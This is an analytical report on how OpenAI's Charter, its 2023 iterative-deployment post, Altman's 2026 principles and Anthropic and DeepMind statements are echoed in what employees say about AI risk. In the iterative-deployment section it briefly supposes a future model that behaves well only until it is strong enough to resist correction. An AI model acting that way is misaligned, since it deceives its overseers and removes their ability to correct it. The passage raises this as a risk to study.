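# How AI companies' published strategy statements shape what their employees say about AI risk

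## What the strategy statements are and what counts as an echo

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) in the world, and each has published accounts of how dangerous the technology could become and why the company keeps building it. A "strategy statement" here is such an account published in a company's name or by its chief executive. Employees of these companies also discuss AI risk in testimony to lawmakers, research papers, open letters and resignation posts, and they often sound like their employer. An "echo" is any such match, whatever its cause. Employees may have used a strategy statement as a template, taking their wording, list of dangers or reasoning from it. But staff may also have shaped the statement, or the employees and the company may both have drawn on ideas already common in the field.

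These are hard to tell apart even in recent cases. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace the frontier". The frontier is the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Pacing it means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and linked it to the letter's website. The employees' text came first, but Amodei had also signed it, so he had endorsed one of the texts being compared and written the other.

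### The companies and their readers

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described itself in the announcement *Introducing OpenAI* (December 2015) as a non-profit research company with no need to earn a financial return. Sam Altman is its chief executive.

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its legal form. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company's founding team had led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's early large language model. The two companies' vocabularies therefore partly share an origin, and a phrase used at both may not have spread from one to the other.

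Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is led by Demis Hassabis and makes the Gemini models. Its main text on the subject is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper with 30 named authors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though each company defines it differently.

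Recruitment is one reason companies publish strategy statements, as Amodei openly says. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. He says there is sometimes a similar effect on customers and the media. He gives no figures, and he has a stake in the claim being believed. Still, if publicity about safety attracts people who already care about it, staff will partly agree with the company before they start work.

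Lawmakers are another audience for this language. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, used OpenAI's mission wording, "benefits all of humanity", in written testimony to a US House subcommittee (2018) about a week after OpenAI published its Charter. *OpenAI public policy agenda* (2026) opens with the five principles from Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published that April, and repeats some of them word for word.

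Critics read these texts too. Altman closed his principles by inviting scrutiny, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* treats them as a likely indirect reply to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic said it published in 2023 because the public was becoming more aware of AI progress. Shah and colleagues wrote partly for rival developers, hoping to build agreement on standards so that competition would not weaken safety. Investors began reading these texts more recently, since OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially in 2026 to go public, according to The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

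Staff also read these statements, and sometimes helped write them. When the Charter came out, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told TNW (2018) that the capability, safety and policy teams had each contributed to the norms the company hoped to see "in ourselves and others". An OpenAI employee who later quoted the Charter may have been repeating something they or a colleague had helped write.

### The documents

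The table below lists the main texts by date. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI argued for what it calls iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger models so that the company and society can learn from each. Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* after *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the benefits of AI. The later essay is dated 26 January 2026 in Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026), and Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* gives its length as 19,000 words. For a June 2026 post by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this report relies on The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Pachocki then published *An Alien Mind* (2026) under his own name on OpenAI's website.

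Misalignment, which appears in the DeepMind row, is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Word counts are approximate.

| Date | Document | Author | Length | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | 430 words | AGI should benefit all of humanity, and OpenAI must work at the cutting edge to help bring that about |
| February 2023 | *Planning for AGI and Beyond* | OpenAI | 1,500 words | Releasing weaker systems first gives everyone time to learn and adapt |
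| March 2023 | *Core Views on AI Safety* | Anthropic | 6,500 words | Nobody knows how hard safety will be, so research should prepare for easy, middling and hopeless cases |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Dario Amodei | Long essay | Powerful AI could bring very large benefits |
| April 2025 | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Shah and colleagues, Google DeepMind | About 145 pages | Of four areas of risk, technical work should concentrate on misuse and misalignment |
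| January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Dario Amodei | 19,000 to 20,000 words | Disaster is plausible but avoidable if democracies move both fast and carefully |
| April 2026 | *Our principles* | Altman, OpenAI | 1,100 words | People at large, and not a few companies, should hold the power that AI brings |
| June 2026 | Post on OpenAI's "third phase" | Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI | Blog post | AI should work alongside people, and an international body should be able to slow frontier development |
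| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,171 employees of AI companies | 160 words | The US government should support tools for pacing automated AI development |
| September 2026 | *An Alien Mind* | Pachocki, OpenAI | Essay | AI companies should coordinate to slow down as needed |
| September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Amodei, Anthropic | Long essay | Capabilities should advance more slowly so that safety work keeps up |
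| November 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Amodei, Anthropic | Long essay | Legislation should include outside evaluators and limits on speed |

The Charter and *Core Views* are clearly company texts and the July letter is clearly a staff text, but several rows fall in between. DeepMind's own safety researchers wrote its paper, and Pachocki signed the employee letter before he published his essay. His agreement with OpenAI's position on slowing down shows little about the company's influence on him, because that position is largely his own.

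Length also matters because a 19,000-word essay contains so many phrases and arguments that a later speaker will match some of them by accident. Accidental matches with the much shorter Charter are far less likely.

### Framing

How a company describes a danger can steer readers toward a particular response. This is usually called framing, and the standard definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Framing can involve up to four things: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, judging it morally and proposing a remedy. In Entman's example, US reporters during the Cold War picked out certain foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression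 and recommended American support for the other side.

Entman allowed that a single sentence can do several of these jobs, and that a text need not do all four. Here is an invented sentence that does:

> Companies that rush to build AI without understanding the risks will sooner or later release a system that nobody can control. Rushing like this is reckless, and governments should require outside tests before any release.

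In the invented sentence, the problem is an uncontrollable system in public hands, the cause is companies in a hurry, the judgment is "reckless," and the remedy is compulsory outside testing. If the writer had instead blamed the state of the science, arguing that nobody knows how to control such a system however slowly companies proceed, testing would look inadequate, and the natural remedy would be more research first, or a ban. The sentence omits that possibility, and Entman thought such omissions could guide an audience as much as what a text includes.

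He illustrated the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. The first programme was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as certain to save 200, but by only 22 percent when it was described as leaving 400 to die.

That result concerns people who had just read a short question about an unfamiliar disease. AI researchers already know their subject and hold views on it. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced the audience. He located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture, which here are the company, the strategy statement, the employee and the wider community of people who work on AI safety. An echo shows that the statement and the employee's speech share a frame,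 but not whether the employee got it from the statement or whether both the employee and the company got it from that community.

### Four grades of echo

Echoes differ in how closely the two texts match. The examples below are invented, and each uses the sentence about sprinting in fog as the company's text.

1. Copied text: whole sentences reused word for word. An engineer posts the company's sentence on social media, unchanged, as her own view.
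2. Shared phrase: a distinctive expression reused in new sentences. "My team has been sprinting in fog since the spring, and I would like to see the road."
3. Shared categories: the same division of risks or scenarios in other words. Suppose the company also sorts the dangers into careless builders, hostile users and unprepared governments. An employee tells a reporter that he worries about labs that cut corners, criminals who get hold of the models and ministries that find out too late.
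4. Shared argument: the same premises lead to the same conclusion, with no wording in common. "Each firm fears losing a month to its rivals, so one of them will ship something it can't switch off. An independent examiner ought to decide when a product is ready."

Coincidence becomes a better explanation further down the list. Two people do not write the same long sentence by chance, but many could reason from commercial rivalry to independent testing on their own. Evidence of conviction, however, tends to get stronger further down the list. An employee can paste a sentence without thinking about it, or because the press office supplied it, but one who restates the argument in her own words has at least followed it. Copied text is therefore the best evidence that a person had contact with the document, but rather poor evidence that the document changed her mind.

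A shared phrase counts as an echo only if it is distinctive. Altman wrote in April 2026, after describing a flourishing future, that "this outcome is not guaranteed". The July letter opens with a dramatically better future and continues "but that outcome is not guaranteed". This resemblance is almost no evidence of an echo, since many people writing about AI would use those words. By contrast, someone who uses the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", almost certainly got it from the Charter, directly or at second hand. Even then, the speaker may have used it only to be understood. Entman, citing the sociologist William Gamson, noted that once a term is widely accepted, people who use another risk losing credibility or confusing their audience.

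When a company leaves a topic out and its staff do too, their silence is weaker evidence of an echo than any of the four. Omissions matter a great deal in framing, but any short statement leaves out nearly everything. Suppose a company's text omits job losses, and 95 of 100 employees who have read it also fail to mention them in a brief interview, as do 90 of 100 who have not read it. Silence is then only about 1.06 times as likely among the readers (95/90), which is almost no evidence of an echo. If 20 readers and one non-reader said "sprinting in fog", the phrase would be 20 times as likely among the readers.

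The July letter that Amodei signed, for example, does not mention biological weapons. He had written about individuals creating them in *The Adolescence of Technology* six months earlier, as Semafor reported, so the omission reflects the letter's length and purpose rather than a change of mind. Silence is more informative when someone has dodged a direct question or stopped raising a subject they used to raise often.

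### Three questions for every case

The same questions apply to each document and the people around it:

1. What did the company write, and when?
2. What did its staff say on the subject before and after?
3. Where do the two differ?

The word "before" in the second question matters because employees who used a phrase or an argument before the company published it cannot have got it from the published text, though they might have got it from an internal draft. The third question helps avoid collecting only matches. Entman's four parts help to locate a disagreement. For example, an employee may accept the company's account of the problem and its cause but reject the remedy.

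This section covers what people said in public. Their private beliefs are mostly unknown, and there are signs that the two can differ. Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July letter although he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a similar doubt about Amodei's recruits, some of whom may praise a safety practice because they want the job and need to seem a good cultural fit. Leaks help a little. The Business Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff at a September 2026 company meeting that the company might pace its development, but it did not report how employees responded.

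## OpenAI's 2018 Charter and the 2026 principles that followed it

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, and staff have quoted it ever since, both to defend the company and to criticize it. Because it contains one very odd promise, it is probably the easiest document in the table above to trace in what people later said.

### What OpenAI promised

The 2018 Charter begins with OpenAI's mission, which is that AGI should benefit all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build such AGI directly, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else do so. The rest of the Charter is organized under four headings.

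Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its primary fiduciary duty (to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own) is to humanity. It expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

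In the Charter's "Long-term safety" section, OpenAI makes an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race in which nobody had time for precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". People usually call this the assist clause, "merge and assist", or "stop and assist".

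The clause leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Even if a rival had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, the clause would apply only if OpenAI's leaders accepted that estimate, agreed that the rival had good values and took safety seriously, and believed that it was ahead of them. They could dispute any of these points, and the Charter doesn't appoint anyone outside the company to decide.

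Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Under "Cooperative orientation", it promises to work with other research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research, though OpenAI already expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns.

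The Charter's second and third headings, on long-term safety and technical leadership, conflict. A company that must stay at the cutting edge helps to create the race it says it fears. An employee who wants to train a bigger model and a colleague who wants to hold it back can therefore both cite the Charter.

Much of this language was older than the Charter. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's filings and found that for 2016 and 2017 the company stated its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole". The filings also said that OpenAI wanted to help the world build safe AI and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. An early employee who talked about safe AI with widely shared benefits could have picked up that language years before April 2018. Repeating the assist clause or the definition of AGI is much better evidence that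 an employee was exposed to the Charter itself.

### How OpenAI taught it

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), Karen Hao reported in a February 2020 MIT Technology Review investigation that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they followed the Charter, and that Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture".

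Hao had spent three days at OpenAI's office and carried out nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends and other experts. Many of the employees insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation. She concluded that competition and the need for money had eroded the company's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration.

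Some readers thought this unfair. In *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a discussion thread for people in effective altruism (EA), a movement with many members who worry about AI, one commenter cited the AI researcher Rao Kambhampati's view that the article had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit. Another called Hao's main criticisms fairly reasonable. The commenters were outsiders who could not check her claims. One allowed that some of her claims about the company's culture might be exaggerated, but none specifically challenged what she wrote about pay.

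If Hao was right, OpenAI gave its staff a financial reason to model their language on the Charter, which makes their statements from those years that echo it harder to interpret. But "adherence" could mean several kinds of behaviour. A manager might reward a researcher for sharing a safety result with a rival lab, which would mean that the Charter changed how people worked. A manager might instead reward her for quoting the Charter in meetings, which would produce many shared phrases but possibly no conviction.

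OpenAI's leaders could also use the Charter to answer some of Hao's criticism. The Charter had said that OpenAI expected to publish less, so an employee could cite it to defend secrecy. One commenter in the thread similarly argued that a company called OpenAI will face demands for openness whatever its Charter says, because most people don't know that the Charter changed the policy. Employees could also cite the sentence about "substantial resources" to defend the "capped profit" company that OpenAI set up in 2019, which limits investors' returns. The Next Web said the company could bend the Charter to fit its need for revenue.

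### Staff who turned the Charter on the leadership

Dario Amodei was one of the first to do this, while he still worked at OpenAI. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 account in The New Yorker. When OpenAI was negotiating its 2019 investment deal with Microsoft, Amodei gave Sam Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the assist clause at the top. Altman agreed to that demand, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now contained a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

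Amodei confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud and eventually got another colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told the reporters that he does not remember this.

The reporters had written records to work from, including memos compiled by OpenAI staff, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever among them (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). But Amodei now runs a competitor, and the story makes his departure in 2020 look principled. His account of the contract is easier to trust than his account of the conversation, because the contract could be checked for a merger provision.

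His "eighty per cent" is a judgment about importance, since the assist clause takes up roughly 50 of the Charter's 430 words. The judgment is debatable because the Charter does not contain the word "merge". Microsoft's veto meant that OpenAI needed its consent to merge with a rival, but OpenAI could still have stopped competing with the rival and lent it researchers or shared its safety work.

The episode is good evidence that Amodei, a senior employee, took the clause seriously enough to fight over it, but weak evidence that the Charter gave him the idea. Staff had helped shape the Charter, so he may have been defending something he already believed or had himself argued for.

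Farrow and Marantz also applied the clause to Altman's later statements. In June 2025 he wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid rise toward superintelligence, and they suggested that under the Charter this was arguably when OpenAI might stop competing and start working with others. That reading is a stretch. The clause applies when another project is about to get there first, and saying that the takeoff has started does not imply that another project is ahead.

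The former employees who went to court in 2025 relied on the Charter more openly. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. In April of that year, twelve former employees asked the judge for permission to file an amicus brief, in which outsiders offer a court information or arguments. They had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, according to NBC San Diego, so together they had been there for nearly all of the time since the Charter was published. They argued that the non-profit structure had been a critical condition of their involvement, The Decoder reported.

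The Charter had some legal weight in this dispute because the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The former employees argued that the non-profit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it gave up its controlling role.

One of the former employees, the researcher Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quotes his conclusion that OpenAI had used the Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract and retain idealistic people "while providing no real check on OpenAI's growth". Markov said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticising the company. Markov inferred from this that Altman was probably insincere about the Charter too.

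OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, but said that the non-profit would remain and the mission would stay the same. The judge later refused to accept the brief, saying that it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions before her, so she never ruled on whether Markov was right.

Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, which gave him a reason to think badly of OpenAI. But he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won, which makes a purely self-interested motive less likely. His inference is still weaker than his testimony, because a chief executive can lie about exit agreements and still mean what he says about AGI.

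Other evidence suggests that safety promises helped OpenAI keep staff. In 2023 the company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, which would work on controlling AI much more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", in a passage that thezvi reproduces. Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it actually received one to two percent. The pledge was separate from the Charter, but it fits the pattern that Markov described.

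We can't infer from this what most employees thought. All twelve had left the company, and most had worked in safety or policy, where people were likely to care about the Charter before anyone taught it to them. Their filing does show how long people used the Charter as a common standard. They accepted its account of the danger and most of its remedy, and complained that the company had abandoned both.

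Less than two weeks later, as Fortune reported, a wider group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a letter against the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's legal purpose of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", alongside Altman's 2017 statement that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. People who had never worked at OpenAI were now using its language in much the same way as its former staff, so a speaker's use of the phrase is, by itself, little evidence of where they learned it.

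### What changed in April 2026

Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, about three weeks after the New Yorker article. He gives five:

1. Democratization: resisting the concentration of power, by giving everyone access to AI and by settling key decisions through democratic processes.
2. Empowerment: giving users wide freedom to pursue their own goals, while minimising harm.
3. Universal prosperity: spreading the gains widely, which may take new economic models and will take a great deal of AI infrastructure.
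4. Resilience: working with governments, other companies and the rest of society against new risks, such as engineered pathogens and cyberattacks.
5. Adaptability: changing position as OpenAI learns more, and being open about it.

The mission sentence survives almost word for word, but much else is different.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | *Our principles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | Systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | None |
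| Rival developers | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Expect periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" before going further |
| Racing | A stated worry | No mention |
| Duty | Primary fiduciary duty to humanity | No mention |
| Publishing research | Most of it for now, less later | No mention |
| Users and products | No mention | Wide freedom for users, and products that do increasingly valuable tasks |
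| Buying computing power | "Substantial resources" | Huge purchases, which Altman defends as serving universal prosperity |
| Named threats | Races, harmful uses and concentrated power | Concentrated power, pathogens, cyberattacks and "corrosive societal effects" |
| Changes to the principles | No mention | OpenAI will explain when, how and why they change |

The term AGI appears 12 times in the Charter and twice in the much longer *Our principles*, so it is about 15 times as frequent per word in the Charter. The two later uses are in the mission sentence and in the phrase "other AGI efforts". The count somewhat exaggerates the change, because Altman also writes of "superintelligence" and "truly general AI". Still, he was writing largely about products that people were already using, while OpenAI wrote the Charter about a machine that did not exist.

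The assist clause specified an action and, roughly, what would trigger it. Altman instead expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure that they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems before OpenAI goes further. The new sentence is broader in that it includes governments and could apply when OpenAI itself is in the lead. But it specifies no trigger and does not commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Amodei could compare a contract with the assist clause and point to a conflict, but it is hard to imagine an employee doing that with the new sentence.

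OpenAI's approach to concentrated power also changed. According to Farrow and Marantz, its founders had worried about an "AGI dictatorship", in which one individual controls the technology, and the Charter addressed this by restraining how OpenAI used its influence. Altman still has this worry in 2026, but his main remedy is to put AI in the hands of as many people as possible, which makes selling more of the product part of the safety plan. He also calls OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "misplaced", and credits the episode with leading the company to iterative deployment.

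The 2026 principles still address safety. Altman writes that OpenAI must build safe systems and continue its technical work on alignment. But in Fortune, the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim objected that neither OpenAI's foundation nor its business group explicitly mentions safety in its mission, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for safety.

### Who uses the new words, and whether the Charter still stands

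The clearest reuse so far is by the company's leaders, in the plan that Altman and Jakub Pachocki published in June 2026. In it, OpenAI says it wants to "empower people broadly", prefers a future in which power is widely distributed, and hopes more of the world will help build a "resilience ecosystem". Altman contributed to both texts, so the match is weak evidence of his influence on staff.

The terms in the 2026 principles will also be harder to trace in what ordinary employees say, because policy people everywhere talk about resilience and empowerment. "Universal prosperity" is more distinctive, and the use of all five terms together would be hard to explain as coincidence. A single mention of the assist clause was enough to point to the Charter.

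OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website on 24 June 2026, two months after Altman's principles appeared. The assist clause also survived the October 2025 restructuring. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the open letter, had expected the clause to disappear by default under an earlier version of the restructuring plan, but lists it as kept "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter".

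OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles in force. It describes the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, and Altman describes his five as "the principles that guide our work". He promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but he does not mention the Charter or explain how its assist clause fits with the new text. An employee who wanted OpenAI to stop competing with a safer rival could still cite the Charter, while a manager who disagreed could cite the 2026 principles.

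## OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and Beyond" and the case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's Charter committed the company to working at the cutting edge of AI but said little about when the public should get to use the results. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, about three months after it launched ChatGPT, Altman argued for releasing weaker systems first and learning from what happens. This became the policy of iterative deployment, and the company's staff have had more than three years to repeat or dispute the case for it.

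### The argument and its gaps

Altman wrote that AGI could do so much good that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. That left the problem of how to get it right, and OpenAI's solution has six steps:

1. Nobody can plan for AGI in advance. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, and ideas that seem right in theory often turn out strangely in practice.
2. Developers should therefore learn from use. If they release weaker systems first, they will face fewer situations in which they have only one chance to get something right.
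3. Gradual releases give everyone else time too. People can try the systems, the economy can adjust and governments can write rules "while the stakes are relatively low".
4. Safety work needs strong models. OpenAI said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, so safety and capability often have to advance together.
5. Caution should rise as AGI gets closer. OpenAI promised to act as if the risks were existential, meaning that they could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. It would change its release plans if the harms of releasing began to outweigh the benefits.
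6. Developers may have to slow down together near the end. OpenAI expected the final stages to go quickly once AI could speed up its own development, and thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe.

The case for learning from use is strongest for harms that appear early and in a mild form. Suppose a company releases a chatbot, students use it to write their essays, and within a term teachers notice and schools change their exams. The company would then know more about misuse, but even years of such experience would teach it very little about a much later model that behaves well only until it is strong enough to resist correction.

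Iterative deployment also suits OpenAI's business, since the company earns money from the models it releases. This doesn't make the argument for the policy wrong, but OpenAI would have had a reason to release its models even without that argument.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepted that gradual change might be better but objected that OpenAI wasn't providing it. He wrote that a gradual plan would be to release one model, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned all they could, and then release the next. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it didn't do lots of research in secret and then release it all at once.

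This is a good objection because it grants Altman's premises. To answer it, OpenAI would need a reason for going fast now, and Alexander guessed at three:

- A careful company that is ahead of its rivals can afford to pause only once or twice. It should save the pause for later, when researchers will have truly dangerous models to study.
- If researchers find the easy improvements to algorithms now, later progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide.
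- An early scare from a weak system would leave the world more time to respond before strong ones exist.

Altman briefly made the point about computers in a footnote to the post. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and for progress after it to be slow.

Alexander doubted all three. Rivals had caught up with OpenAI within months, so it had no secure lead to use up. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, told him they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. The whole plan also required AI companies to behave much better later than they were behaving at the time.

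His better-known objection is to OpenAI's promise to become more cautious over time. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A reader might be pleased at first, then wonder whether the threat has a clear starting point, whether that point has already passed, and why the company is still pumping oil.

Alexander acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because every bit of warming does damage, whereas a weak chatbot may hurt nobody. But he argued that harmless chatbots can still speed up the field and leave less time for safety research. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for superintelligence had moved from 2043 to 2031, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted. OpenAI had said it would grow more cautious, but had not said how close to AGI it thought it was or what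 would show that it had got closer. He still welcomed the post and hoped it would turn OpenAI from a laggard on safety into a model for other companies.

### What Altman changed in the draft

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, commented on the post before it came out. He later published *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, which shows Altman's draft alongside his comments and the final text.

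| Draft | Soares's comment | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a situation with only one chance | It doesn't help with the problems of this kind that he expects | "Avoid" became "minimize" |
| AGI should amplify "human will" | A good future takes more than giving everybody more power | AGI should amplify "humanity" |
| Safety and capability often have to advance together | Capability is far ahead, and people will die if that continues | Altman kept the claim and added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase |
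| OpenAI would change its plans if the downsides grew | Too vague | Altman specified plans "around continuous deployment" |
| A gradual transition is better than a sudden one | Continuous deployment won't smooth out the sharp changes he expects | No change |
| Developers may need to slow down together | Nice in principle, but he doubted that continuous deployment would help | No change |

We can't credit Soares with all of these edits. Altman also thanked "the OpenAI team" and other readers, including Jack Clark, who was by then at Anthropic. Some employees who later agreed with the post may therefore have helped shape it, as with the Charter.

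Soares thought Altman had reworded sentences to make room for more points of view without changing his mind on the major disagreements. The edits mostly fit that description. "Minimize" is easier to defend than "avoid", but the remedy is the same. The new sentence about the ratio is a bigger concession, because OpenAI admits there that safety and capability could advance together and still leave safety too far behind. OpenAI didn't say how to measure the ratio, though.

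Soares also wrote "hooray" next to OpenAI's promise to treat the risks as existential. He hoped that endorsing such ideas in public would make the company's culture more likely to absorb them, but he doubted that it had done so yet. He thought OpenAI was on track to get everyone killed, regardless of what it wrote.

### Copied text at the Department of Energy

Eight months later, someone at OpenAI pasted parts of Altman's post into a presentation for the US Department of Energy. Lane Dilg, OpenAI's Head of Strategic Partnerships, spoke on a panel about private-sector uses of AI on 26 October 2023, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *SEAB Public Meeting Agenda* (2023). The slides on the department's website aren't labelled with a speaker or event, but they were very probably Dilg's, because she was the only OpenAI speaker on the agenda and the slides went online that month.

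OpenAI's slides reproduce three passages word for word:

- 75 words from the start of "The short term", on releasing stronger and stronger systems and gaining experience with them
- the next 56 words, on what people and governments can do during a gradual transition
- 56 words from "The long term", on AI that speeds up science and its own development

That makes 187 words, or about an eighth of the post, and the headings are also the same. This counts as copied text, which is the closest grade of echo.

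The sentences that didn't make it onto the slides are at least as interesting. From the rest of "The short term", whoever made the slides left out these points:

- Most expert predictions have been wrong, which makes it hard to plan in a vacuum.
- OpenAI is becoming more cautious as its systems approach AGI.
- It will operate as if the risks are existential.
- It would significantly change its plans if the downsides of releasing came to outweigh the upsides.
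- Companies like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.
- Major governments should have insight into large training runs.

They left out a warning from "The long term" that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world". They also stopped copying mid-paragraph, right after the prediction that change will come quickly in the final stages. This left out the next sentence, in which Altman wrote that coordination among developers to slow down "will likely be important".

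The post presents the speed of the final stages as a reason for restraint. The slides mention it after a list of uses for AI in the department's fields, from climate modelling and fusion to nuclear weapons design, so an official could easily take it as good news about science.

The omission may have an innocent explanation. Slides have to be short, the department runs national laboratories and cares about science, and Dilg may have talked about the risks aloud. The copied text mentions regulation, and the last slide includes a promise of safety research and independent evaluations. But whoever copied the last passage very probably saw the sentence after it, so this omission is more informative than most.

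Dilg's slides are evidence of which parts of the argument OpenAI chose to present to a government audience. They include the case for releasing models but omit the case for slowing down. They reveal almost nothing about what Dilg herself believed, because she was representing OpenAI, the text uses "we", and her job was to build partnerships. ViVE's speaker profile *Lane Dilg* describes a career of more than 15 years in the public sector before she joined the company.

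### An employee who came first

A researcher's own blog is better evidence of what he believes than an official presentation. Boaz Barak, who describes himself as a member of OpenAI's alignment team and a professor of computer science at Harvard, argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, January 2025) that there would be no discrete "AGI moment". He didn't expect a clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert research by itself and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. He also expected safety to depend on "defense in depth" rather than one brilliant idea. This means stacking several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses, and working on safety both before and after release.

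Altman made the same argument in his 2023 post. He wrote that the first AGI would be only one point on a continuum, and he wanted to keep learning after release. But the two texts share no distinctive wording, and many people outside OpenAI hold the same view.

Barak also departed from the post on one point, warning against hoping that an AI scientist would arrive and solve all the problems. In the post, Altman hoped that AI would help come up with new alignment techniques in the longer term.

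Barak's post more closely matches OpenAI's next major statement. In March 2025, about six weeks after the post, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, which rejected the idea of preparing for a single "AGI moment" and made "defense in depth" one of its five core principles. Barak had already used both phrases.

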